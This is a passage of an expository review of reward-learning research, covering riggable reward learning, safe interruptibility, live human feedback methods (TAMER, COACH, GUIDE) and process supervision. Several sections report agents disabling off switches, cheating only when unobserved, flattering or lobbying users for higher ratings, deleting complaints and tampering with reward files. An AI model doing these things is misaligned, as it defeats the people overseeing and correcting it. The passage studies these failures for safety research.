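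Freezing the reward model requires less of the agent, since it works even for algorithms that don't plan. However, it prevents people from correcting the agent's reward during the episode.

### Learning a reward that the agent cannot influence

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn what to value while acting on it. In its main example, a child will become a banker or a doctor, whichever the first parent they ask recommends. The reward is 10 for being a banker and 1 for being a doctor.

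If the parents are certain to agree, their answer is settled before the child asks either of them. Armstrong and colleagues call this kind of learning uninfluenceable, because what the child ends up valuing depends only on facts about the world. But if the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the career by choosing whom to ask. The researchers call this kind of learning riggable, meaning that the agent's actions can change which reward function it learns on average.

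Riggable learning can lead an agent to behave in a way that is worse by every standard it might adopt. Suppose asking the mother loses the child 1 point, whichever career follows. The child still asks her, because doing so yields 10 − 1 = 9 points, while asking the father yields only 1. Yet whether the child becomes a banker or a doctor, it would have been better off without the penalty.

The agent may also avoid feedback. Armstrong and colleagues built a small grid containing the parents, money for a banker and a stethoscope for a doctor, where each move reduces the reward by 0.1. In one test, both parents would say "doctor" if asked. Until the agent asks, its reward function is an even mixture of the two careers, so it expects half of 10 for taking the money. It learned to take the money without asking anyone, for an expected reward of 5 − 0.1 = 4.9. Judged by the answer either parent would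 have given, it earned −0.1. An agent that used the mother's answer as its standard took the stethoscope and earned 0.9.

In an intermediate case, the agent can't shift the average but can still manipulate the result. Suppose a coin toss decides which colour an agent plays at chess, and the agent is rewarded for winning. Before the toss, the agent can arrange to be rewarded for a win by the other side instead. White and black are each still rewarded half the time, so the average hasn't moved, but the agent now only has to lose on purpose to get the reward. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process unriggable but influenceable.

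They explain the remedy with an analogy. If an agent is told to maximise whatever reward somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago, it can't influence its instructions. If the reward will be written an hour from now, the agent can write it itself. A frozen reward model is like the first case, and live feedback is like the second.

The designer can also use later feedback by telling the agent to maximise the reward that somebody would have written in the envelope in an hour's time if the agent had never been switched on. The agent may still scribble in the real envelope, but it learns nothing from doing so about what would otherwise have been there. In Everitt and Hutter's version, the agent predicts the feedback that a fixed, safe policy would have received and judges its own plans by that feedback. They describe a practical way to train a question-answering system like this, in which the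 designer randomises whether anyone reads the answer.

Another approach treats feedback as evidence of what the user wanted all along. If the agent knows that flattery makes its user rate generously, it learns nothing from a generous rating that follows flattery, so it gains nothing by flattering her. The designer must specify how likely each kind of feedback is, given what the user wants and what has happened to her. If the designer wrongly trusts an ignorant adviser as much as an expert, the agent may average their answers. The agent also has a reason to learn more about what the user wants, and Everitt and Hutter warn that it might interrogate her forcefully to find out.

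These methods would allow feedback during an episode, but they depend on predictions or assumptions about people that are hard to get right. Freezing the reward model requires no such predictions or assumptions. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process that people can modify while it runs "will almost certainly be riggable". This strongly supports the premise of waiting, though they hope for a compromise that is almost unriggable and still easy to modify.

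### Interrupting an agent during an episode

Even if people withhold feedback until the trajectory is complete, they may need to stop the agent early. An interruption also lets people influence the agent while it is acting, so the agent might learn to avoid being interrupted. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong showed that whether it does depends on the learning algorithm. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended this result to other cases where the action carried out can differ from the one the agent chose.

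Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, show why. Both estimate the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s by adding the immediate reward r to an estimate of what comes next:

Q-learning: r + γ × (the highest Q available in the next state)

Sarsa: r + γ × (the Q of the action that actually follows)

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching a goal at the end of a corridor, where a supervisor stops it half the time. The agent can disable the off switch first, which reduces its reward by 2. Without discounting, Sarsa gives the direct route a value of 5, the average of 10 and 0, and gives disabling the switch first a value of 8, so the agent disables it. Q-learning calculates values as if the best available action will follow, which here is to keep walking. This gives the direct route a value of 10, so the agent leaves the switch alone.

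Langlois and Everitt tested this in a grid world with an off switch. Agents trained with Q-learning tended to leave the switch alone, and so did agents trained with a variant of Sarsa that uses the action the agent would have chosen rather than the one carried out. Agents trained with ordinary Sarsa learned to disable the switch, as did those trained with an evolution strategy, which tries variations of a whole policy and keeps those that get the most reward.

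The algorithms that ignored interruptions also ignored damage to themselves. In another grid, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions became random. The agent trained with Q-learning drank the whisky, while the one trained with ordinary Sarsa didn't.

In a third test, a supervisor first checked how the agent would behave in a simulation. The agent could choose to work in the simulation or in reality, and in either place it could do the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Honest work paid 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting the flaw paid 1 point more in each. If the agent chose reality but would have cheated in the simulation, the supervisor aborted the real task, which cost it 3 points. Each algorithm settled on the same behaviour in all 100 of its training runs:

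- Q-learning chose reality and tried to cheat, and the supervisor kept catching it.
- Ordinary Sarsa chose the simulation, where nobody would stop it from cheating.
- The evolution strategy behaved honestly in the simulation and cheated in reality.

The evolution strategy earned the most reward, but Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning is preferable here because its failures make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor.

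These results are encouraging for interruptions, but they don't show that live feedback is safe. Q-learning ignores changes to its later actions but still learns from every reward it receives. In the lobbying example, it would learn that lobbying leads to a payment of 5. The agents that avoided asking their parents in Armstrong and colleagues' experiment were also trained with Q-learning. If the algorithm ignores interruptions, a designer could therefore withhold feedback until the end of the episode and still keep a stop button. However, the proof for Q-learning requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state, which a supervisor who always blocks dangerous actions would prevent.

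### Influence on later episodes

Freezing the reward model during an episode doesn't stop the assistant from influencing rewards in the next one, because the user's feedback eventually updates the model. Suppose the assistant lobbies at the first step of a two-step episode, and the update then raises the reward for the first step of the next episode to 5. If it works at the other three steps, it earns 1 in the first episode and 5 + 1 = 6 in the second, for a total of 7. Working throughout earns 2 + 2 = 4. Training on each episode separately still discourages lobbying, because lobbying earns 1 in the first episode and working earns 2, but training on the total reward encourages it.

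A designer can introduce the second kind of training without meaning to. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies algorithms that change their own future inputs. A program that recommends content, for example, can change its users' tastes or drive some of them away. An incentive to do this can stay hidden under one training method and appear under another. The researchers demonstrate this with meta-learning, in which an outer process adjusts how a system learns based on its results. Both meta-learning and Q-learning sometimes failed their tests for such incentives, but passed with the researchers' proposed mitigation.

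The outer process could be as ordinary as a company training several email assistants for a month, treating every episode separately, and keeping the one with the highest total reward. If one of them happened to lobby its users, their more generous feedback would count in its favour. To prevent this, the company would have to compare the assistants using a measure that their lobbying couldn't have changed.

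Lobbying can spread even if training never passes credit between episodes. Suppose a user normally gives 2 points for two steps of work, but the assistant happens to spend one of those steps lobbying her, and she is flattered and gives 5. A reward model could fit both scores by valuing a step of work at 1 and a step of lobbying at 4. Lobbying would then earn 4 points immediately in later episodes until the reward model is next updated. Waiting until the end of the trajectory removes the agent's reason to influence feedback for the sake of later rewards in the same episode, but the final feedback may still be distorted. The agent can also falsify the record, for instance by deleting a complaint, and a person who sees the whole trajectory may not notice.

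Freezing the reward model also does not stop an agent that can edit the frozen file. Everitt and Hutter doubt that isolating or encrypting the reward function would hold back a sufficiently capable agent indefinitely. The user can also affect the reward without giving feedback. If the assistant is rewarded when a visit is arranged, it may gain by pressing her to accept an inconvenient date.

How much these limits matter depends partly on the length of an episode. A two-minute game leaves little time for a faulty reward model to do harm. An assistant that works for a month under a frozen model could exploit a loophole for weeks, and in the continuous, single-life setting that Armstrong and colleagues study, there is no later episode that could use the feedback. A designer can divide the month into daily episodes and update the reward model each evening. If the assistant gets no credit on Monday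 for Tuesday's rewards, it has no incentive to influence the feedback that shapes those rewards, but it also has no incentive to prepare for Tuesday's work. With one-step episodes, this becomes myopic optimisation, in which the assistant considers only its immediate reward.

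## The case for feedback while the agent acts

An agent that gets no feedback until the end of an episode can repeat a mistake many times before anyone corrects it. This is dangerous if the agent is driving a car or working beside people. Some researchers have therefore built agents that learn from a person who watches and scores their behaviour as it happens.

### TAMER

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced a method called TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". A trainer watches the agent on a screen and presses one key for good behaviour and another for bad. At each step, the program does the following:

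1. It checks whether the trainer has pressed a key since the last step and turns any key presses into a number.
2. It compares this number with the signal that its model of the trainer predicted for the agent's recent actions. If the model predicted 0.2 and the trainer gave 1, the error is 0.8.
3. It adjusts the model to reduce the error.
4. It predicts the trainer's signal for every action now available, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction.

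If the trainer presses nothing, the model stays as it is, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention or may be satisfied.

TAMER is a form of myopic optimisation, so the trainer's scores have to account for an action's later effects. To assign credit, the program only has to work out which action in the last second or so the trainer was scoring.

TAMER divides each feedback signal among recent actions according to how long people take to react. One of Knox and Stone's tasks was Mountain Car, in which a car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The agent acted about every 0.15 seconds, and the program treated each key press as a reaction to something 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier. If a key press arrives just as an action ends, that action gets no credit. The action before it gets 25 per cent, and the two before that get 37.5 per cent each.

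Live scoring by human trainers gave agents a fast start in Tetris and Mountain Car, but not the best final performance. Nine people trained agents to play Tetris, and by their third game the agents cleared about 66 lines per game on average. The best earlier programs cleared hundreds of thousands, but they needed thousands of games and had still learned nothing after 500. In Mountain Car, agents trained by 19 people did better over the first five episodes than agents that learned alone with Sarsa. After that, the version of Sarsa tuned for longer training caught up.

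### COACH and the changing meaning of praise

TAMER's model works best if a trainer's score for an action in a given situation never changes. Knox and Stone had suspected that trainers would expect more as the agent improved. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested this by asking online workers to train a virtual dog to walk to a goal without crossing certain squares. The workers scored each step from −50 (a mild electric shock) to +50 (praise and treats).

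The researchers programmed the dog's behaviour in advance. In the first two episodes it behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the group. In the third it behaved passably for everyone, taking a safe but roundabout route. On average, the first step of that episode earned praise from people who had seen the dog behave badly (+9.8) and punishment from those who had seen it behave passably (−18.3) or well (−10.8).

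MacGlashan and colleagues propose that human feedback resembles the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then behaves as usual. V(s) is the return it can expect if it behaves as usual from state s onward.

Suppose the email assistant has to arrange a visit and doesn't know when its user is free. It can guess a date, suggest one from her calendar or ask her. If these are worth 2, 6 and 10, the advantage of each action changes as the assistant learns:

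| Action | Value | Assistant always guesses (V = 2) | Guesses half the time, asks half the time (V = 6) | Always asks (V = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 2 | 0 | −4 | −8 |
| Suggest | 6 | +4 | 0 | −4 |
| Ask | 10 | +8 | +4 | 0 |

Early in training, the user praises the assistant for asking. Once it always asks, she has no reason to comment. She also praises it at first for suggesting a date but later criticizes it for doing so, although the suggestion is still just as useful.

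The dog experiment fits this pattern only partly. A dog whose performance stays passable has an advantage of zero, but people gave it −18.3. They may have been annoyed that it hadn't improved. The result is good evidence that feedback depends on the agent's current policy, but weaker evidence that it equals the advantage.

### Treating praise as a fixed reward

Suppose TAMER trains the assistant from the early scores in the table. Its model predicts 4 for suggesting a date and 8 for asking, so the assistant asks. The user gets used to this and now gives it only a 1 when it asks. Each 1 lowers the model's prediction for asking, as if the earlier 8 had been too high. Once the prediction falls below 4, the assistant starts suggesting dates instead, even though the user praised it every time it asked. If the user had stayed silent instead of giving a 1, the prediction would not have fallen, because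 TAMER learns only from key presses.

MacGlashan and colleagues produced this failure on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. Using TAMER, they trained it with many quick rewards to stay still when it saw a ball, and then to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When they showed it both, it correctly stayed still. They rewarded it once for this, and it drove forward.

An agent that adds up scores over time can also fail by misbehaving on purpose, since it can earn more that way if the user praises it for returning to good behaviour more than she scolds it for lapsing. MacGlashan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which agents that treated feedback as reward learned to repeat cycles of behaviour that earned praise.

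Their own algorithm, COACH ("Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans"), uses each score to change the policy directly:

change in θ = α × f × ∇ log π(a | s)

θ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers, α sets the size of the change and f is the trainer's score. The last term is the direction of change in θ that makes action a more likely in state s. Any praise makes the action more likely, any criticism makes it less likely and silence changes nothing, so fading praise doesn't undo what the agent has learned. MacGlashan and colleagues prove that COACH reaches a policy that no small change would improve if the scores match the advantage on average. A real trainer can't see the agent's policy and has to estimate it by watching.

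With COACH, the TurtleBot learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in less than two minutes each. It learned only three of them with TAMER. One of the researchers did the training, so this was an expert demonstration.

COACH also applies feedback to earlier actions, with a weight that shrinks at each step back in time. On the TurtleBot, the weight halved in about half a second for ordinary scores. For a score of +4, it took nearly four minutes to halve, so that the trainer could reward a whole sequence of actions. Because that weight shrinks so slowly, a later +4 would also reward an earlier attempt to influence the trainer.

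### Learning from images in 15 minutes

TAMER and COACH originally used simple models, and designers had to pick out the relevant features of a scene. Later versions used neural networks to learn from images.

In *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017), nine people trained agents to play the Atari game Bowling. The researchers first trained part of the network to compress images from random play, so that human feedback had to teach only the remaining part. The program also stored every feedback score and learned from it repeatedly. Each person trained an agent for 15 minutes and gave roughly 1,000 scores. On average, the agents overtook their trainers after 7 minutes and an expert player after 15. Six of the nine agents ended up playing better than their trainers. Agents trained with the original TAMER learned nothing useful in the same time.

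Warnell and colleagues contrast Deep TAMER with the clip comparisons of Christiano and colleagues, whose agents needed about 10 million steps in a simulator. Deep TAMER needed only thousands of steps, and no simulator while the person was training it. That makes live scoring attractive for robots, which can't practise at thousands of times normal speed. But the researchers tested only one game, bowling, and trainers usually waited two to four seconds to see how many pins fell before they scored a throw, so they were often judging the result of a short attempt rather than the action itself.

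Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, extended COACH to Deep COACH in a similar way and tested it in Minecraft. Their agents learned to walk to a gold block and to patrol the edge of a room, each in 10 to 15 minutes and with fewer than 100 scores. Most of the early scores were negative, and the trainers gave fewer as the agent improved. Agents trained with Deep TAMER sometimes forgot what they had learned and never recovered, while those trained with Deep COACH usually recovered after a few updates. Two of the researchers did all the training and ran the game at a fifth of its normal speed so they had time to react.

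### GUIDE

These studies left open whether ordinary people could train agents this way. *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) recruited 50 adults with no experience of the tasks or the algorithms. Participants moved a mouse pointer up and down a scale while they watched, instead of pressing keys, so the program received a score at every step. The tasks were a version of Bowling, a search for treasure in a maze and a game of hide-and-seek in which the agent chased a moving target.

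GUIDE adds each human score to the game's own reward and trains the agent on the sum, with a discount factor of 0.99. Unlike TAMER and Deep TAMER, it therefore treats the score as a reward and gives earlier actions credit for later scores. A second network learns to imitate the trainer's scoring at the same time. After 10 minutes the trainer stops, and this network supplies the scores for another 10 minutes of training.

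In the maze tasks, agents trained with GUIDE had success rates up to 30 per cent higher than agents that used the same algorithm without human feedback, and they reached those agents' final success rate in half the time. Averaged over all 50 trainers, GUIDE beat an improved version of Deep TAMER by up to 40 percentage points. Human feedback made little difference in Bowling, where the agent gets a reward after every roll. This suggests live scores help most when the task's own rewards are rare.

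Part of GUIDE's lead over Deep TAMER may come from the game's reward, which only GUIDE used. Zhang and colleagues also didn't compare live scores with scores that people gave while watching a recording. Their results show that detailed human feedback helps, but not that people have to give it during the episode.

The trainers also varied widely. Zhang and colleagues gave them six short tests of skills such as reaction speed and mentally rotating shapes, and trainers who scored higher tended to train better agents.

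### Different scores for the same behaviour

Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, reanalysed the scores from those 50 people. They used an image-recognition network to find moments when the agent had behaved in almost the same way. In the two maze tasks, the same person often gave such moments very different scores. Ji and Chen also picked out pairs of near-identical clips at least 100 steps apart and again found very different scores. The pattern was less clear in Bowling.

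Ji and Chen suggest that people first reward an agent for exploring and later expect it to head for the goal. That would fit the dog experiment, but lapses of attention and slow reactions could produce the same mismatch. Ji and Chen's analysis doesn't separate these causes.

People are also inconsistent when they have time to think. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports cases in which a person rated the same chatbot answer twice, giving it 87 and 54 in one case and 47 and 1 in another. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) analysed 404 people who answered repeated moral questions over at least three sessions. Their answers were less stable when the questions were harder. Waiting until the end of the trajectory would therefore not make people's scores consistent.

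Comparisons seem to suffer less from changing standards. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed language models. They included only models that had not changed. The share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and by 1.90 points when they followed the same voters over time. But among votes for one answer over the other, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024. These changes took months, whereas a GUIDE session lasted minutes, so the study supports the general point about standards but does not explain the maze scores.

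Ji and Chen get this benefit of comparisons without asking people to compare anything. Their method, Pref-GUIDE, assumes that a person's standards hardly change within five seconds. It compares every pair of the 10 scores in each five-second window, which gives 45 comparisons. If two scores differ by less than 5 per cent of the scale, it records a tie. It trains a reward model on the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula. When the person stops scoring, the reward model provides the feedback instead.

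With the 15 trainers who did best on the skill tests, this method beat GUIDE in all three tasks. With all 50, it did slightly worse than GUIDE in the treasure hunt. Ji and Chen then had the 50 trainers' reward models vote on each pair of clips and trained a new model on the share of votes. This worked best with both groups of trainers, and in the two maze tasks it beat a detailed reward written by experts. Pooling everyone's scores worked less well in those tasks. Voting works well when many people want the same thing, but an assistant with only one user can't use it to learn her preferences.

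### Corrections and questions

A live observer can also step in before the agent does damage. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) gives the example of a robot that crosses a room without knowing that it should avoid vases. Someone watching can stop the robot and show it another route, which protects the vase and gives the robot an acceptable action to copy, while someone who scores the trajectory afterwards can only mark it down for a broken vase.

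Their robot can also choose what to ask. It groups similar situations together and asks more often in groups where earlier answers showed that its predictions were wrong. It can ask the person to approve an action, choose the safer of two, correct it or demonstrate a better one. It chooses between these by weighing how much each kind of answer is likely to teach it against the effort required and the chance of getting a reply. It also somewhat favors kinds of question it has rarely tried.

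In simulations of four tasks, the robot learned to avoid side effects from relatively little feedback. But Anand and Saisubramanian assume that every answer is immediate and correct, and that a person's willingness to answer doesn't change. The evidence on live scoring makes both assumptions doubtful. An agent that chooses its questions can also choose ones with convenient answers, like the robot that asks a loaded question in Everitt and Hutter's example.

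The timing of questions matters too. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 44 people sorted objects in a virtual workshop while a robot carried crates around them. They gave the robot a thumbs up or down for whether it kept enough distance. One group could give feedback whenever they liked, while the other had to answer a prompt after every third crate.

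The prompts produced more feedback, an average of 9.2 answers per person compared with 5.2, and the researchers found no clear difference in mental workload. But 93 per cent of the prompted answers were positive, compared with 78 per cent of the voluntary ones, and the voluntary answers matched much more closely how safe people said they had felt. The prompts may have missed the worrying moments, and people may have been more generous because the prompts came just after a delivery. The robot didn't learn from any of the answers, so the experiment shows only that the voluntary ones carried more information about safety. The researchers also excluded four people who gave no feedback, and such silence is a practical problem for any system that relies on people to speak up.

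Live feedback also requires someone to keep watching. Most of the Tetris trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they thought they couldn't improve the agent further. People can score an agent constantly for ten minutes, but few would do it all day for an assistant. Corrections and occasional questions take less attention, and the agent doesn't have to learn from them at once. If a user objects to an email the assistant is about to send, the program can block it immediately and save the correction for training after the episode, so the reward model can stay frozen until then.

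## Step-level feedback for language models and software agents

People can judge an agent's individual steps without watching it live. A language model usually writes out its reasoning as it solves a problem, and people can mark that text line by line afterward. Researchers call this "process supervision" and use "outcome supervision" for judging only the final result. A step is usually one line of reasoning or, for an agent that operates software, one action such as a click.

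### One solution, two sets of labels

Suppose a model has to work out how much of a garden is grass. The garden measures 10 metres by 6 metres and contains a square pond with 2-metre sides. The model writes four steps:

| Step | What the model writes | Outcome label | Step label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The garden covers 10 × 6 = 60 square metres | Correct | Correct |
| 2 | Each side of the pond is 2 metres long | Correct | Correct |
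| 3 | The pond covers 2 + 2 = 4 square metres | Correct | Incorrect |
| 4 | The grass covers 60 − 4 = 56 square metres | Correct | Incorrect |

Step 3 is wrong because the area of a square is one side multiplied by the other, not added to it. The final answer is right only because 2 + 2 and 2 × 2 both equal 4.

These labels follow the scheme in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. A program can produce the outcome labels by comparing the final answer with the correct one, and it gives every step the same label. People produce the step labels by marking the first major mistake. That step and all later ones count as incorrect, so step 4 gets a bad label even though its arithmetic is sound.

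Training directly on outcomes makes all four steps more likely, including the mistaken rule in step 3. If the next pond has 3-metre sides, that rule gives 6 square metres instead of 9. Training on the step labels discourages the rule straight away. Step labels are also more precise when the answer is wrong. If the model gets the first three steps right and then writes 60 − 4 = 54, the outcome labels mark all four steps as incorrect, while a person marks only the last step as incorrect.

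A reward model trained on outcome labels learns to estimate how likely the solution is to reach the right answer, while one trained on step labels learns to estimate how likely it is that every step so far is correct. After step 3 of the garden problem, the first estimate should be high and the second low.

### The first experiments

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* tested both kinds of supervision on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, using a model with 70 billion parameters. People marked 1,560 of the model's solutions, producing 9,856 step labels. To compare training methods, the researchers had each model write 96 solutions to every test problem. A program then chose one, using either the most common answer or a reward model's scores. For each method, people checked the reasoning in 200 solutions with correct answers.

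| What the model learned from | How the program chose a solution | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Reward model trained on outcomes | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Reward model trained on outcomes | 14.8% | 4.4% |
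| Human-written solutions | Reward model trained on people's step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Models trained on final answers got almost as many problems right as models trained to imitate human-written solutions, but their reasoning contained many more mistakes. In one solution, the model correctly calculated that a man uses 6 face masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied by 2 to get the right total for two days.

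Step labels from people added little once there was a reward model. Training the reward model on step labels instead of outcomes reduced reasoning errors from 4.4 to 3.5 per cent, a difference much smaller than the disagreement between the people who checked the solutions. The reward model trained on outcomes had apparently learned to check steps too. Its predictions matched people's step labels 85 per cent of the time, but outcome labels, the kind it was trained on, only 77 per cent. The researchers suspect that recognising a bad step is easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold outside maths. A wrong step in maths seldom leads to a right answer, whereas manipulating a user can lead to a good rating.

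One version of the experiment used a form of myopic optimisation. The model generated 96 candidates for each step, and the program kept the one scored highest by the reward model trained on people's step labels. The model learned to imitate the chosen steps. Its final answers were wrong 12.9 per cent of the time, compared with 12.7 per cent when the program chose whole solutions using the reward model trained on outcomes.

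In 2023, Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison on a larger scale with MATH, a harder collection of problems. They collected 800,000 human step labels and released them as the PRM800K dataset. On MATH, step labels clearly worked better than outcome labels. Using a reward model trained on step labels, the system solved 78 per cent of a representative sample of the test problems. Step labels were also more effective when a program chose which solutions people labelled.

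People can also report what kind of mistake they have found. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, had workers mark errors in paragraph-long answers to factual questions. The workers' marks covered irrelevant or repetitive text within sentences, false or unverifiable claims in whole sentences, and missing information in the answer as a whole. A separate reward model learned to detect each type of error. Apart from a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, the reward at the end of a piece of text was

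reward = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + w₃R₃

where each R is one reward model's score and each w is its weight. A score counts only at the end of the stretch of text that it covers. Relevance had a weight of 0.3 and accuracy 0.5, with scores of +1 for no error and −1 for an error. A short sentence that is relevant but false therefore earns 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2.

The same workers also compared complete answers in pairs, with four answers per question. Detailed feedback took about as long as these comparisons, roughly six minutes per question. Workers agreed with each other more about specific errors than about which answer was better. In the final test, people preferred the model trained on detailed feedback in 30.5 per cent of cases and the model trained on comparisons in 24.5 per cent, with ties in the rest. The lead was modest, but the model trained on detailed feedback also made fewer errors of every type.

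Another of their experiments isolates the effect of granularity. An existing program, trained on human ratings, scored the toxicity of text. One model got a single reward for each complete passage, while another got a reward after each sentence, equal to the fall in toxicity that the sentence caused. These changes add up to the total change over the passage, so both reward schemes rank complete passages in the same order, but the sentence rewards also show which sentences raised the toxicity. When each model wrote four passages per prompt, the most toxic one scored 0.081 on average with sentence rewards and 0.130 with passage rewards.

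### Step labels without people

Human step labels are expensive, especially in subjects where the labellers have to be experts. Much of the later work therefore produces them automatically. In a common method that *MM-PRM* (2025) describes, the model continues from a given step several times, and a program counts how often it reaches the right answer:

step score = successful continuations / all continuations

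If six out of eight continuations succeed, the step scores 0.75. This method requires only the correct final answer, but it scores the step by its results. In the garden example, a model that continues from "the pond covers 4 square metres" will almost always subtract 4 from 60, so the mistaken step 3 will score close to 1.

Researchers still use human labels. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) trains on a fifth of PRM800K after removing duplicates, and adds solutions with only outcome labels.

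Others have extended step scoring to fields outside maths, where correctness is often harder to judge. *PRO-Step* (2026) scores models that search for documents while they reason, so each step has to be both logical and supported by the documents. Its reward model writes an explanation before it gives a verdict. *BioPRM* (2026) judges each step of a biology laboratory protocol separately from the protocol as a whole. The labelling rules in *VersaPRM* (2025) mark a step as bad if verifying it would take extensive effort. This keeps labelling quick, but could also teach a model to avoid correct steps that are hard to verify.

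Reward models trained to score steps may also be unreliable on harder problems. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that they usually fail on maths problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and that they do worse than language models prompted to critique a solution step by step.

### Agents that take many steps

Researchers often test software agents on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. A program checks whether each attempt succeeded, and training that compares whole attempts gives every action in an attempt the same credit. *What and When to Distill* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that only two or three of the dozen actions in a typical ALFWorld attempt change anything important. Several recent methods try to identify the actions that matter without human step labels.

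**Adding step scores to the outcome.** Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RLAnything*, have a language model judge every step and add its average verdict to the outcome:

Rᵢ = O + λ × (S₁ + … + Sₘ) / m

Rᵢ is the reward for step i. O is 1 if the attempt succeeded and −1 if it failed. Each S is one verdict on the step, 1 if it was useful and −1 if it was a mistake or made no progress. Wang and colleagues ask for three verdicts and set λ, the weight of the step score, to 1. If all three verdicts agree, a useful step in a failed attempt gets −1 + 1 = 0 and a bad one gets −2.

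The judging model also keeps learning. Its reward depends on how well each verdict agrees with the combined score Rᵢ, so it learns partly from outcomes. In OSWorld, where agents operate a computer, this approach raised success from 40.4 per cent to 48.3 per cent with a fixed judge, to 49.6 per cent with a learning judge, and to 52.1 per cent when the system also adjusted task difficulty. On computer tasks, training on the step scores alone worked better than training on the results of human-written checking scripts.

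However, the judge still made many mistakes. In ALFWorld, its accuracy on individual steps rose from 47.0 to 56.4 per cent, measured against verdicts from a stronger language model, not a person.

**Comparing steps in the same situation.** The training algorithm in *RLAnything* compares each step with steps at the same position in other attempts, but the fifth step of one attempt may have little in common with the fifth step of another. Fan and Liu (2026), in *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, describe methods that instead group steps that agents took in the same situation:

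A = (R − average R in the group) / (standard deviation of R in the group + ε)

A is the credit for the step, R is the attempt's final reward, discounted by the number of steps remaining, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. Suppose an agent reaches the same search results in four shopping attempts. In two, it opens the page for a blue jacket and succeeds. In the other two, it opens the page for a green jacket and fails. Ignoring the discount, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so their average and standard deviation are both 0.5. Opening the blue jacket's page therefore gets a credit of about +1, and opening the green jacket's page gets about −1.

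A step with no counterpart to compare it with gets no signal, just as a single answer gets none when training compares complete answers. A step also gets no signal if every attempt in its group ends equally well. Grouping steps by the current page alone creates larger groups, but it can mix steps from agents with different histories or goals. When Fan and Liu compared only steps with matching histories, 33.7 per cent of steps in WebShop and 44.5 per cent in ALFWorld got no signal from the comparison.

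Their method, ProGPO, partly fills this gap by giving credit for progress:

progress credit = V(next state) − V(current state)

V is the average final reward of attempts that passed through a state. If 40 per cent of attempts that reach a product page succeed, and 70 per cent of those that reach the checkout do, moving from the product page to the checkout earns 0.3. When few attempts share a state, the method also uses results from similar states. This reduced the share of steps without a signal to 22.3 per cent in WebShop and 33.1 per cent in ALFWorld.

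With a small model of 1.5 billion parameters, ProGPO succeeded in 90.1 per cent of ALFWorld tasks and 71.5 per cent of WebShop tasks. Giving every step the same credit achieved 75.8 and 56.8 per cent. The best earlier methods that compare individual steps had already reached 87.8 and 67.6 per cent, so most of ProGPO's gain over equal credit came from comparing steps. One of the earlier methods did better than ProGPO on ALFWorld tasks with two objects, succeeding in 99.1 per cent of them compared with ProGPO's 84.6 per cent.

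**Letting the outcome set the direction.** Li and colleagues use what the environment returns after each action, such as an error message or a changed page. A copy of the agent, called the teacher, sees this response and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of the action. The agent's own probability for the token does not take the response into account. The difference between the two becomes a weight:

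Δ = log(teacher's probability) − log(agent's probability)

w = exp(Δ) after a better-than-average attempt, or exp(−Δ) after a worse one

The algorithm limits w to a fixed range and uses it to scale the credit from the outcome. If seeing the response makes a token 10 per cent more likely, w is 1.1 after a good attempt and about 0.91 after a bad one. A sensible action in a failed attempt therefore gets a smaller penalty. Because w is always positive, it can't turn a penalty into a reward. However, the method also trains the agent directly to imitate the teacher's actions, so the update doesn't depend only on the outcome.

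With a 7-billion-parameter model, this method succeeded in 90.0 per cent of ALFWorld tasks and 80.1 per cent of WebShop tasks, 14.7 and 16.0 percentage points higher than when every step received the same credit. Feedback closely tied to the action worked better than showing the teacher more information, such as a longer stretch of the future trajectory.

All three methods calculate their combined step credits after the episode ends, because they need its outcome. An agent can therefore benefit from step-level credit even if its reward model stays frozen during the episode. However, if a person judges the outcome, the agent could still influence that judgment.

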